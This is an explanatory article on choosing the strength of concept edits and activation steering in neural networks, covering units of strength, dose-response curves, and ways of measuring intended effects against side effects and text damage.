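# Choosing the strength of a concept edit: dose-response curves and Pareto frontiers

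## What a concept edit is and why its strength must be chosen

A concept edit changes a neural network's hidden activations, the intermediate results of its computation, to make one human-understandable concept stronger or weaker in the output. The concept might be a bone spur in an X-ray, the wing colour of a bird, or a grateful tone in text. The edit applies to a single computation and leaves the network's weights, the numbers set by training, unchanged. Researchers use concept edits to correct classifiers' mistakes, to test whether a network relies on a given concept, and to control the behaviour of language models, where this is called activation steering.

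Every edit has a strength, or dose. A very weak edit leaves the output unchanged. A very strong one damages outputs that nobody wanted to change, and can make a language model produce repetitive or meaningless text. There is often a useful range in between. To find it, evaluators run the same test at many strengths, compare the gains and losses, and choose a strength.

### Activations and the residual stream

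A neural network is a series of layers. Each layer takes in a vector (a list of numbers) and outputs a new one, whose entries are the activations at that layer. Usually, h denotes the activation vector at the layer under study. A language model has one such vector, with thousands of entries, at every layer for every token (a word or part of a word).

In transformers, the architecture behind current language models, each layer passes the next a vector called the residual stream, which is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result to it, and information persists there unless a later layer deletes it. An edit to the residual stream can therefore reach every later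 layer, which gives the edit its power over the output but also makes its effects hard to confine.

### How researchers locate a concept

Editing a concept requires knowing which activations carry it. Most methods assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, so they represent it as a vector.

One way to find the direction is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes h as input and outputs the probability that the concept is present. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of steering methods on two Gemma-2 language models, uses a linear probe. Its output is sigmoid(h · w), where the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training adjusts w until the outputs fit the labels. The learned w is the concept's direction.

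A simpler recipe needs no training at all. Collect activations from examples with the concept and from examples without it, average each group, and subtract:

v = mean(h with the concept) − mean(h without it)

Wu and colleagues used 72 examples of each kind per concept. They trace the technique to 2016 work on image generation that extracted "attribute vectors" for visual traits. A vector of this kind is called a steering vector when it is added to activations to change the output.

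Sparse autoencoders work without labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild h as a sum of a few active features out of a very large stock:

h ≈ b + f₁(h)d₁ + f₂(h)d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ(h) is the feature's activation, which is zero for nearly all features on any given token. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token. Researchers label a feature by looking at the text that activates it. One of these features activates on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

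A direction that is good for detecting a concept may be poor for editing it. On AXBENCH, the linear probe and the difference of means detected concepts almost equally well, scoring 0.940 and 0.942, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. As steering vectors they scored 0.098 and 0.239 out of 2, even though Wu and colleagues picked the best strength for each concept separately. So a probe's accuracy is weak evidence about what an edit along its direction will do, at any strength.

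### Adding a vector and clamping a feature

The commonest edit is addition:

h ← h + αv

The number α is the strength. An α of zero changes nothing, and a negative α pushes against the concept. If v has length 1, α is the distance the activations move. The shift is the same for every input, whether the concept was already prominent or absent.

Clamping instead sets a feature's activation to a fixed value c. With a sparse autoencoder, the formula that Wu and colleagues give for this reduces to

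h ← h + (c − f(h))d

which is an additive edit whose size depends on the input. Suppose c is 5. Where the feature's activation was 0, the clamp raises it by 5. Where it was already 8, the same clamp lowers it by 3. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses addition for exactly this reason, since a clamp can amplify a feature in some contexts and suppress it in others. Wu and colleagues also tried a one-sided version that acts only where the activation is below c.

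Clamping sets a feature's activation to a fixed value c instead of adding a fixed amount to it, but somebody still has to choose c. Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times the highest activation they had observed for it, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. For other features they used three or five times the maximum. *AbsTopK* (2025) describes setting c below zero to suppress a concept, although a standard autoencoder never produces negative activations. Ordinary inputs don't produce any of these values. Wu and colleagues tried fourteen values from 0.4 to 100 times the maximum and found that clamping did worse than addition on average, though it improved markedly on the larger of their two models.

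The literature does not always distinguish adding from clamping. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes its method as adding a constant in the direction of a feature, but for details it refers readers to *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which uses clamping. Wu and colleagues list the same study under clamping. A "steering factor" of 5 in one publication and an α of 5 in another may therefore refer to different operations as well as different scales.

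### Concept bottleneck models and ordinary hidden layers

The right size of an edit seems obvious in one family of networks, where the natural choice is to set a concept to its true value. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built classifiers that first predict a set of human-specified concepts and then compute the final answer from those predictions alone. One of their models graded arthritis in knee X-rays from ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space. If a radiologist sees that the model has a concept wrong, she can replace the prediction with the true value, and the network recomputes the grade. In a simulation with the recorded true values, correcting just two concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a grade that runs from 0 to 3.

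Replacing a network's predicted concept values with the true ones helps only if the network's concept matches the human one. When Koh and colleagues trained a model with too little weight on concept accuracy, this replacement slightly increased its final error.

Their second task was to identify 200 species of bird from 112 yes-or-no attributes. In two of the three versions of the model, the final stage took in logits, the raw scores that a sigmoid turns into probabilities. A probability of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite logit, so Koh and colleagues could not simply copy in the true value. Instead, they set the logit to its 95th percentile over the training data if the attribute was present and to its 5th percentile if it was absent, an early case of an edit strength fixed by convention. They called the rule "ad-hoc" and suspected that it partly explained why edits helped these versions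 less. To check, they trained a model whose final stage used probabilities instead. Edits worked better there, but the error before any edit rose from 0.199 to 0.224. Five years later, *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) still reports the percentile rule as the practice. It explains that the rule is used because such a model specifies how to get from the internal score to the concept but defines no distribution of scores for a given concept value.

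In an ordinary hidden layer, no single entry of h stands for wing colour, and no dataset records the "true" activation vector for a bird with black wings. Koh and colleagues noted that even when a probe finds a combination of neurons that predicts a concept well, it is unclear how to change the activations so that only that concept changes. In *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024) train a probe on a small labelled set, search for a new activation vector that matches the desired concept values according to the probe while staying close to the original, and pass the result to the remaining layers. This makes an ordinary classifier editable, but someone must also choose the weight λ, which sets how much agreement with the probe counts against closeness to the original vector.

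When the steering vector is the raw difference of means, a strength of α = 1 moves the average activation without the concept exactly onto the average with it. This is a reason to choose α = 1, but the match holds only for averages and disappears once researchers rescale the vector to length 1, as Wu and colleagues do. For vectors learned by training, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* that a fixed factor of 1 during training fails to give effective steering. The usual remedy is a grid search over strengths for each vector, which can mean sampling hundreds of edited responses each time. They call this process brittle because small changes in the factor matter. They instead learn the strength together with the direction, which removes the search for each vector but requires tuning learning rates and starting values once for each layer of a model. Whether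 the learned strength is acceptable still depends on what else it does to the output.

### Target and non-target outputs

An edit's target outputs are the ones it should change, and its non-target outputs are all the others. If an editor sets a bird classifier's wing-color concept to black, the predicted species is a target output and may change. The classifier's estimate of beak shape is a non-target output and should not change. For a language model, the non-target outputs include nearly everything it can do, such as answering factual questions, following instructions and writing grammatical sentences.

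The editor's intention determines the line between them, and the network's internal organisation may not match it. In Anthropic's study of 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet, turning up a feature for awareness of gender bias raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views shifted answers about immigration by 21.6%, while the immigration feature shifted them by only 3.9%. These shifts occurred at strengths that left general knowledge largely intact.

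Such spillover is common. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) steered language models towards one behaviour at a time and measured many others. Steering one behaviour changed the other in 33% to 50% of the pairs tested, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. On Gemma-3-4B, steering initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent affected 9. Steering in random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007, well below the smallest detectable effect of 0.10 to 0.12, so noise does not explain the result. These side effects are not always harmful, but an evaluator who measures only the target behaviour will miss all of them.

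### The borrowed idea of a dose-response curve

Researchers who work on concept edits have borrowed some vocabulary from pharmacology, where a substance can help at one dose and harm at another. A dose-response curve plots a measured response against the dose. It is often S-shaped, and the dose that produces half of the maximal effect is called the EC50. Pharmacologists distinguish potency, meaning how small a dose suffices, from efficacy, meaning how large the effect can become. People who evaluate edits tend to use "efficacy" more loosely, to mean how far an edit achieves the intended change at whatever strength they are testing.

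A second curve shows toxicity, and comparing the two gives the drug's margin of safety. A common measure of this margin is the dose that is toxic to half of the subjects divided by the dose that is effective in half. It is about 2 for the heart drug digoxin and about 100 for the sedative diazepam, so digoxin requires careful monitoring, while diazepam leaves much more room for dosing error.

Different concept edits produce similar dose-response curves. *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) injected gratitude, or a sense of lacking control, into language models that stand in for human survey respondents. The measure of whether the feeling had taken hold changed steadily with the dose. In the gratitude test, the lowest dose had less effect than an ordinary written prompt, and the highest had more. But at the highest dose, only 72%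 of answers in the gratitude test and 77% in the other test were still in a readable format. The strongest effects were therefore measured only on the readable answers, which may not be typical.

Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, takes the analogy furthest. Pinto fits S-shaped curves to find the EC50, or midpoint, of the same edit in plain chat and in an agent setting, where the model works with tools over several turns. On Llama-3.1-8B the midpoint rose from 4.8 in chat to 5.9 in the agent setting. In one test on Qwen2.5-7B it fell from 33.0 to 20.6. A strength tuned in chat would be somewhat weak for the first agent and much too strong for the second. Comparing the settings at a single dose can hide this shift, because in each of the five cases Pinto could score, the edit looked stronger in the agent setting at some doses and weaker at others.

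The analogy with drugs fails in two places. A drug's toxic dose is defined for a population of patients and a specified injury to the body. An edit's curve is measured on prompts that the evaluator picked, and the harm is to other outputs of the same model. If the evaluator picks different prompts or a different list of outputs to protect, the margin changes even though the edit stays the same.

The drug analogy also fails because α has no agreed unit, whereas a milligram is the same in every patient. The highest doses in Pinto's tests ranged from 13 on one model to 4,096 on another, and Pinto declines to compare them directly. Ratios of doses within one model are easier to compare. The dose that produced half of the full effect was 886 units lower in the agent setting than in chat for Gemma-3-12B, and 12 units lower for Qwen2.5-7B, but for both models it was about 62% of the chat dose. The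 same α can also amount to a different dose at different layers of one model. *Genesis Steering* (2026) multiplies its nominal dose by 1.36 on one model and 1.14 on another to allow for larger activations at the layer it edits. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) found α too unreliable for comparing methods, and instead matches them on how far each edit shifts the model's output probabilities.

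## Units of edit strength

Researchers state edit strength in at least six units: the raw coefficient α, a multiple of the concept's largest natural activation, a fraction of the typical size of the layer's activations, an angle of rotation, a target probability for a probe, and the share of tokens that receive the edit. Each unit makes a different set of edits comparable. Converting between units requires a few measurements, which take little compute compared with a sweep, but readers cannot convert if the evaluator published only α.

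### The raw coefficient

The raw coefficient α is enough to order doses in a sweep of one vector at one layer of one model, but its values do not carry over to other models. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, tuned α the same way on two models to make text less toxic, more fearful or sadder. Their steering vectors had length 1 in both models, but they chose α values of 2 to 2.5 for Llama 3.1 8B and 30 to 35 for Gemma-2 2B.

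Raw coefficients can also produce a false finding. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered models towards concepts such as Paris and measured how much more likely the matching words became. With a raw vector and a raw coefficient, the effect grew steadily across the Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, which made larger models look easier to steer. But the same raw injection ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation's length across these models, with no clear relation to model size.

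The trend disappeared when they made any one of three corrections: fixing the unit, changing the scoring, or choosing the layer and strength on held-out concepts. The three faults had therefore produced it together. With all three corrected, the effect rose by 0.31 per doubling of model size (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.73), so a moderate real trend is still possible.

### Multiples of the largest natural activation

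The features of a sparse autoencoder activate on different scales. A strength of 10 is extreme for a feature that never exceeds 5 on ordinary text but unremarkable for one that reaches 50. Dividing the strength by the feature's largest activation in a sample of text puts features on a common scale. A value of 1 then matches that maximum, and anything higher is beyond what occurred in the sample. The tenfold setting of the Golden Gate Bridge feature uses this unit.

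The maximum is an unreliable unit because a single odd sentence can determine it, and scanning more text can raise it but never lower it. Two evaluators who scan different amounts of text can therefore assign different multiples to the same edit. Publishing the maximum along with the multiple removes the ambiguity.

### Fractions of the activation norm

The norm of an activation, written ‖h‖, is its length as a vector. Dividing the length of the push by the norm gives a pure ratio, which evaluators can compare across layers and models. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, defines it as

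η = ‖αv‖ / r

where r is the mean norm of unedited activations at that layer. Raj studies seven behaviours, among them flattery and refusal, and first rescales their vectors to a common length within each layer, so that an equal α also means an equal push for every behaviour. The sweeps run over α, and Raj reports η next to the settings chosen.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses each token's own norm instead of the layer's average:

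h ← h + α‖h‖v

Here v has length 1, and α runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. This definition moves tokens with longer activations further, whereas Raj's moves every token the same distance. The difference hardly matters where norms are nearly constant. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, found fairly uniform norms in the middle and later layers of most Llama and Qwen models, but much larger variation across most layers of Gemma. On Gemma, "half the norm" is therefore ambiguous unless the evaluator specifies which norm.

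*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steers a vision-language model along a fear direction, objects to using the activation norm as the unit. At the layers it edits, activations had norms of about 244 to 391, but the average activations with and without fear were only 33 to 59 apart. A strength of one full norm would therefore be about seven times that difference, enough to produce degenerate text. *FearCaut-Qwen* instead sets α = 1 to the raw difference of means.

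This is a stronger argument against treating 1 as a natural setting than against using the norm as a unit. One contrast in that model is about 0.14 of the norm, so a sweep starting at 0.1 would have begun in the right region. A strength of 1 is meaningful in contrast units, but the unit depends on the examples used to compute the two averages.

A more serious difficulty is that dividing the push by the activation norm corrects for scale but does not guarantee that two layers tolerate a push of the same relative size. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the push from a given coefficient grows in proportion to the layer's activation norm. In a model with 2 billion parameters, that norm rose from about 75 at layer 22 to about 188 at layer 24. The same coefficients therefore produced a push about 2.5 times larger at layer 24, where steering failed because the text became incoherent. The paper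 attributes the failure to the larger push, but the push was the same fraction of the norm at both layers.

### Angles, and a worked conversion

Adding a vector v to an activation h usually changes both the direction and the length of h. Aparin and Gaintseva separate these two changes and describe direction by a concept score, the cosine of the angle between h and v. The score is 1 when h and v point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. An evaluator can then either turn every activation by the same number of degrees or bring every activation to the same concept score.

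The evidence for using angles comes from seven language models and four datasets. Probes trained on activations rescaled to length 1 detected the concepts about as well as probes trained on the original activations, while probes trained only on the length did little better than chance. The concept therefore lies mainly in the activation's direction, although the length still affects how fluent the edited text is.

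To see how the units relate, suppose v has length 1, α is 10, the typical norm is 20 and the concept's largest natural activation is 5. The edit is 10/20 = 0.5 of the norm and 10/5 = 2 times the maximum. If v is at right angles to h, the edited activation is the diagonal of a rectangle with sides 20 and 10. It makes an angle of arctan(10/20), or about 27°, with the original, and its length is √(20² + 10²) ≈ 22.4, an increase of 12%. Other values of α convert in the same way:

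| α | Fraction of norm | Multiple of maximum | Angle | Change in length |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| 5 | 0.25 | 1 | 14° | +3% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 2 | 27° | +12% |
| 20 | 1 | 4 | 45° | +41% |
| 40 | 2 | 8 | 63° | +124% |

The fraction and the multiple are proportional to α. The angle grows more and more slowly as α increases and never reaches 90°, so evenly spaced values of α give very unevenly spaced angles.

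The effect of α also depends on the starting direction of h. If h begins at 60° to v, an α of 10 turns it by 19° and lengthens it by 32%. If h begins at 120°, pointing partly away from the concept, the same α turns it by 30° and shortens it by 13%. A single α therefore turns the activations of different tokens in a sentence by different angles. Some methods that rotate activations, or blend the original with an altered version, have no coefficient to compare with α. Aparin and Gaintseva therefore search for the α that gives the same average concept score as a given rotation.

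### A target probability for the probe

An evaluator can also decide what the probe should read after the edit and work out the strength from that. Take a linear probe whose logit is g = w·h + b. Moving h a distance α along w/‖w‖ raises the logit by α‖w‖, and no other direction raises it faster. The least strength that brings the probability up to a target p* is therefore

α = (logit p* − g) / ‖w‖

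where logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose the current logit is −1, a probability of 27%, and ‖w‖ is 0.5. For p* = 0.9 the target logit is about 2.2, so α = (2.2 + 1)/0.5 ≈ 6.4. A target of 0.99 needs 11.2, and 0.9999 needs 20.4. An activation that already meets the target needs no edit, whereas a fixed α would push it anyway.

Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use this rule, adopted from an earlier technique called GCAV, in *RAPTOR*, a method of training probes for steering. They applied it layer by layer on four datasets, aiming for a probability of 0.9999 when adding a concept and 0.0001 when removing it. Depending on the task, between 54% and 83% of layer-prompt combinations needed an edit, and all of those edited then hit the target, as the formula guarantees.

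The strengths needed to reach the target probability had a long tail. Across the eight tasks, the median ranged from 3.6 to 12.4, the 90th percentile from 21 to 67, and the maximum from 67.5 to 249. The extreme values came mostly from late layers. For turning neutral text negative, the median was 3.6, but layer 25 required 184. On each dataset, the largest strength was higher for removing the concept than for adding it. Part of the spread may reflect scale, if activations in those late layers also have larger norms. Even so, an evaluator who fixes only the target probability does not control the strength of the edit, and may want to cap it.

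The edit strength needed to reach a target probability also depends on how the probe was trained. A flat boundary separated the training examples perfectly in 152 of the 168 cases that Gao and colleagues checked. On such data, training can increase ‖w‖ without limit, because each increase makes the probe more confident in correct answers. Doubling w and b in the example above would leave every classification unchanged, but the current logit would become −2, ‖w‖ would become 1, and the α needed for p* = 0.9 would fall from 6.4 to 4.2. Gao and colleagues prevent unlimited growth with a penalty on large weights, tuned on validation data. Other researchers can learn little from a target probability unless they also know ‖w‖ and the penalty.

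A confident probe also does not imply a large change in the output. In a blinded test on movie-review prompts, Gao and colleagues set the strength by the same rule and had a language model rate the target sentiment in the output. The rating rose from 1.74 without steering to 2.88 with it, on a scale from 1 to 10.

### The weight λ in classifier edits

The classifier edit of Laguna and colleagues also aims at a probe reading. Its new activation h′ is the one that minimises

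λ · L(q(h′), c′) + d(h, h′)

Here q is the probe, c′ holds the desired concept values, L measures the disagreement between the probe's predictions and c′, and d is the distance from the original. They use cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers, for L and mainly Euclidean distance for d. For concepts that the user leaves alone, c′ contains the values predicted before the edit, so the first term also discourages changes to any of these concepts that the probe covers.

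A simplified case shows what kind of dose λ is. Take a linear probe for one concept, measure both terms as squared errors, and let G be the gap between the desired value and the probe's current reading. The cheapest way to change the reading is to move along w, so write h′ = h + sw. The quantity to minimise becomes

λ(G − s‖w‖²)² + s²‖w‖²

Setting its derivative with respect to s to zero gives s = λG/(1 + λ‖w‖²). The reading changes by s‖w‖², so the edit closes a share of the gap equal to

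λ‖w‖² / (1 + λ‖w‖²)

With ‖w‖ = 1, the share of the gap closed is 17% at λ = 0.2, 44% at λ = 0.8 and 76% at λ = 3.2. It approaches 100% without reaching it. The distance moved also stays below G/‖w‖, the shortest distance that would close the gap completely. An added vector has no such limit, because doubling α always doubles the size of the edit, however far the activation has already moved.

The effect of a given λ, like that of a given target probability, depends on the scale of the probe. With ‖w‖ = 0.5, λ values from 0.2 to 3.2 close only 5% to 44% of the gap. With cross-entropy loss and a desired value of exactly 1, the edit has no fixed maximum, because the logit can always rise further. But the gradient shrinks as the probability nears 1, so at high λ the distance moved grows only about as fast as the logarithm of λ.

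Laguna and colleagues set λ to 0.8 in their main experiments, as an "average case", without tuning it. They also tried 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2 on synthetic data and on animal photographs, giving the classifier the correct concept values. On both datasets, a higher λ always improved the final predictions more. For the synthetic data, they plotted the activations before and after the edit, along the two directions in which they vary most. At λ = 0.2 the edited activations mostly stayed near the originals, but at 0.4 many already lay outside the region the originals occupied, even though accuracy kept improving up to 3.2.

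The curve has no visible peak because the concept values were correct. The desired value was the true one, so a stronger edit brought the probe's reading closer to the truth without pushing past it, and the final prediction used more accurate information. Accuracy on the target also doesn't reflect how unusual the activations have become unless the later layers start to make more mistakes.

The same procedure pushes the prediction towards an error if the concept values are wrong; Laguna and colleagues show that false values can make a classifier label a grizzly bear as a polar bear. Their sweep therefore supports a high λ when the person making the corrections knows the right answer and the classifier relies on the concepts for that data. On two sets of chest X-rays, edits at the default λ did not help the original classifiers. The sweep also does not establish an upper limit for edits that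 test what a network would do if a concept were different. In those tests, an unusual activation, rather than the concept, could cause the new output.

### The share of tokens that receive the edit

Most steering methods edit every token that a language model generates. Eshraghi and colleagues instead edited each token with probability p. They kept α at the value tuned for editing every token. On Llama 3.1 8B, editing half the tokens preserved over 95% of the reduction in toxicity. On the emotion tasks, editing about 70% of tokens preserved over 75% of the effect. On Gemma-2 2B, the text became more repetitive and less fluent as the share of edited tokens rose.

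For each share, they then searched for the α that added the most fear while keeping the text fluent. On both models, this α tended to rise as the share fell. Larger pushes can partly make up for fewer pushes, and vice versa, so α alone does not define a dose. An α tuned for editing every token will tend to be too weak when only a few are edited, and one tuned for editing a few may be too strong when all are edited.

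Even together, α and the share of tokens edited don't specify how the edits are distributed across texts. An average share of a quarter can mean that nearly every text receives a short edit or that half of them receive none. In a variant of the method, Eshraghi and colleagues made one random choice per text, either editing an opening window of tokens or leaving the whole text alone. Three of their settings on Gemma-2 2B used the same α and edited between 26% and 29% of tokens. Scattering the edits at random lowered the toxicity score by 0.19, editing a 64-token window in half of the texts lowered it by 0.11, and editing a 32-token window in nine texts out of ten lowered it by 0.23.

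The distance the activations moved in these experiments also differs from α, because Eshraghi and colleagues adjusted each activation after adding the vector. They rescaled it to its original norm, which leaves only the rotation, and limited its component along v to between 0 and 40. In one test on Gemma-2 2B, these safeguards and a penalty on repeated words cut perplexity from about 82 to 30. Perplexity measures how unlikely the text is under a reference language model. Reusing the α of 35 without the rescaling and the limit would apply a different edit.

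## Measuring the intended effect and the damage

Drawing a dose-response curve requires measuring both the intended effect and the damage at every strength. Researchers have several ways of measuring each, and the same edit can look safe on one damage measure and harmful on another.

### Measuring the intended effect

With language models, the most direct test is whether the concept appears in the output. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024), Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues steered four models towards ten topics, including coffee, yoga and San Francisco. They used 210 open-ended prompts and counted a success whenever the topic's name appeared in the 30 generated tokens. This test is easy to run and repeat, but an output that only repeats the word "Yoga" also passes.

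Many concepts have no fixed vocabulary, so evaluators measure them with a trained classifier or use another language model as judge. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, had GPT-4o-mini split each of 14 behaviours into weighted criteria and then score answers from 1 to 5. For persuasiveness, the criteria were a clear argument, an appeal to the audience and a confident tone. Such scores need to be compared with the unedited model's scores. Answers to exam questions scored 4.9 for professionalism before steering, which left little room for improvement, while humour started at 1.0. Because the scores clustered at 1 and 5, an average of 3 may mean that half the answers show the behaviour fully and half not at all.

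Measuring token probability reveals effects too weak to change the text. Bhalla and colleagues added up the probability the model gave to words related to the topic. Every method raised this total, even where the topic never appeared in the output. With sparse autoencoders, though, the total stayed well below one in a thousand.

If the concept determines which of two words, a or b, comes next, evaluators often use the logit difference, ln(p(a)/p(b)). Suppose a model gives "locks" a probability of 0.6 and "lock" 0.2, and an edit swaps the two values. The logit difference goes from 1.1 to −1.1. But it is also −1.1 if the edit lowers the probabilities to 0.002 and 0.006, which leaves nearly all the probability on other words. The sum of the two probabilities distinguishes these cases, since it is 0.8 after the swap and 0.008 in the second case.

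With classifiers, an evaluator can set concepts to their true values and count how many more final predictions are correct, as Koh and colleagues and Laguna and colleagues did. A rise in accuracy is good evidence that the edit works. If accuracy does not change, either the edit failed or the later layers make little use of the concept.

### Why the probe behind an edit cannot certify it

Evaluators can also check whether a probe detects the desired concept in the edited activations, but they have to use a different probe from the one that guided the edit, because success on the guiding probe is guaranteed. In the *RAPTOR* experiments, every edit reached its target on the guiding probe, yet the judged sentiment of the text rose only modestly.

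The editing probe may also rely on properties that only correlate with the concept. Bhalla and colleagues trained probes that classified every training and test example correctly on all ten topics, but edits along the probes' directions worked less well than several alternatives. They suspect that the probes had picked up accidental correlations in the training sentences. If a probe relies partly on a correlated property, an edit along its direction also changes that property, and anyone who measures the edit with the same probe will count that change as success.

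Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, therefore train separate validation probes. They test edits on BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, using sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The edit should change the number of the subject, "boy", from singular to plural without affecting the number of the nearby noun, "keys". They train the editing probes on 40% of the sentences and the validation probes on another 40%, and test on the rest. They also select the validation probes' sentences so that the two numbers are statistically independent, so a validation probe can't improve its accuracy by using one noun's number to predict the other's.

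They then compute two scores. Completeness measures how close the validation probe's reading of the target comes to the goal. If the subject should now be plural with probability 1 and the probe gives 0.9, completeness is 0.9. Selectivity is

1 − (change in the reading of the other property) / (largest possible change)

If the probability that "keys" is plural falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the change is 0.2 out of a possible 0.8, so selectivity is 0.75.

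Canby and colleagues compared methods in BERT's last layer, each at the strength that gave the best harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity. A linear method that moves activations across the probe's boundary reached a completeness of 1.00 and a selectivity of 0.72. Three methods that follow the gradient of a nonlinear probe reached 0.73 to 0.89 for completeness but only 0.37 to 0.40 for selectivity. Two methods that erase the subject's grammatical number, rather than replace it, scored about 0.3 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. Selectivity dropped for every method once the strength was high enough.

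The gradient methods changed BERT's choice of verb most at strengths above their best one, where completeness was nearly perfect but selectivity was much lower. Damage to other properties may explain part of that effect. A large change in behaviour is therefore weak evidence that an edit changed only the intended concept.

Validation probes are trained on unedited activations, so their readings become less reliable as edits become stronger and the activations more unusual. Canby and colleagues think this may explain why the erasing methods score low on completeness, since no real sentence has a subject without a number. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same scores to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the much smaller Pythia-70M. Independent validation probes allow an equal comparison of its methods, including one that edits activations without a probe.

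### Measuring damage to text and abilities

Perplexity is a common measure of damage to text. It is the exponential of the cross-entropy, the average of −ln p over a text's tokens, where p is the probability a model gave each token. An evaluator can compute it with a reference model on text the edited model writes, or with the edited model on ordinary text.

The first version can wrongly give repetitive text a very good score. If a word has already occurred 20 times in a row, a reference model gives it a high probability of appearing again. At a probability of 0.99 per token, the perplexity is about 1.01, almost the lowest possible value. When Bhalla and colleagues scored edited text with Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity did not agree with judged quality, so they set the results aside. The second version avoids this problem because the text is fixed, but it doesn't test what the edited model writes.

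The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the model's next-token probabilities before the edit, p, with those after it, q:

KL = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x))

The KL divergence between the original and edited models' output distributions should be close to zero on prompts unrelated to the concept. It detects small changes but does not distinguish harmful ones from harmless ones. For example, if an edit lowers the probability of the first of two answers from 0.9 to 0.6, the divergence is 0.23 nats, but the model still prefers that answer. If the probability falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the divergence is only 0.0008 nats, but the preferred answer changes. An average over many prompts can also hide a large change on a few of them.

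A standard measure of repetition is Distinct-2, the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number. One word repeated to fill a 20-word text gives 19 two-word sequences, all identical, so the text scores about 0.05. Distinct-2 does not detect fluent nonsense or factual errors.

A judge model can rate fluency and relevance together. Bhalla and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to rate coherence, which they define as grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt. As a check, people blindly rated 100 outputs from each model. The correlation between the human and judge ratings was 0.94 for Llama3-8B but 0.71 for GPT2-small. Scores from a rule-based grammar checker also agreed well with the judge's, but they don't measure whether an answer is about the right subject.

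Some tests define coherence much more narrowly. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) defines it as the share of responses that answer "True" or "False", and interprets an edit's effect only while that share stays high. This excludes outputs that are no longer answers, but a model that answers "True" to every question would still get a perfect score.

Benchmark accuracy measures whether the model can still do useful work. A popular choice is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. It can detect a loss of knowledge or reasoning even when the model still writes fluently, but it is insensitive to changes in tone, opinion or honesty.

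In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) show how far these measures can diverge. They steered 13 language models to change the topic, sentiment, readability or toxicity of summaries. In one test, they steered towards simpler language and had GPT-5-mini judge 250 summaries for simplicity, faithfulness to the source and fluency. The table compares GPT-5-mini's scores with Distinct-2 and with BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning to a reference summary.

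| Strength | Simplicity | Faithfulness | Fluency | BERTScore | Distinct-2 |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.44 |

At a strength of 0.5, the summaries were simpler and the judge found almost no damage, but BERTScore and Distinct-2 had already fallen. Simple language uses fewer different words, as Braun and colleagues point out, so it is more repetitive. It also differs more from a reference written in ordinary newspaper English. Both automatic measures probably counted part of the intended change as damage.

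Braun and colleagues report that as strength increases, the model first invents facts that suit the concept and later repeats words. One article was about the airline Finnair, which had been criticised over flights in Ukrainian airspace. A small Llama model, steered towards positive sentiment at a strength of 1.5, wrote that people had praised the airline for reassuring passengers. Perplexity and repetition scores would probably not flag that sentence. The order of decline is not universal, since fluency fell faster than faithfulness in the readability test. This fits their observation that steering sentiment causes more invention than steering style.

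### Scoring the effect and the damage together

Bhalla and colleagues plotted coherence against success rate, with each edit strength as one point on a curve. They compared sparse autoencoders, probes and steering vectors with two lens methods, which translate activations into scores for words in the model's vocabulary. The lens methods reached success rates of about 0.5 and 0.6 while average coherence stayed within one point of the unedited level. The other editing methods had worse trade-offs, and asking the model to mention the topic worked better than all the editing methods.

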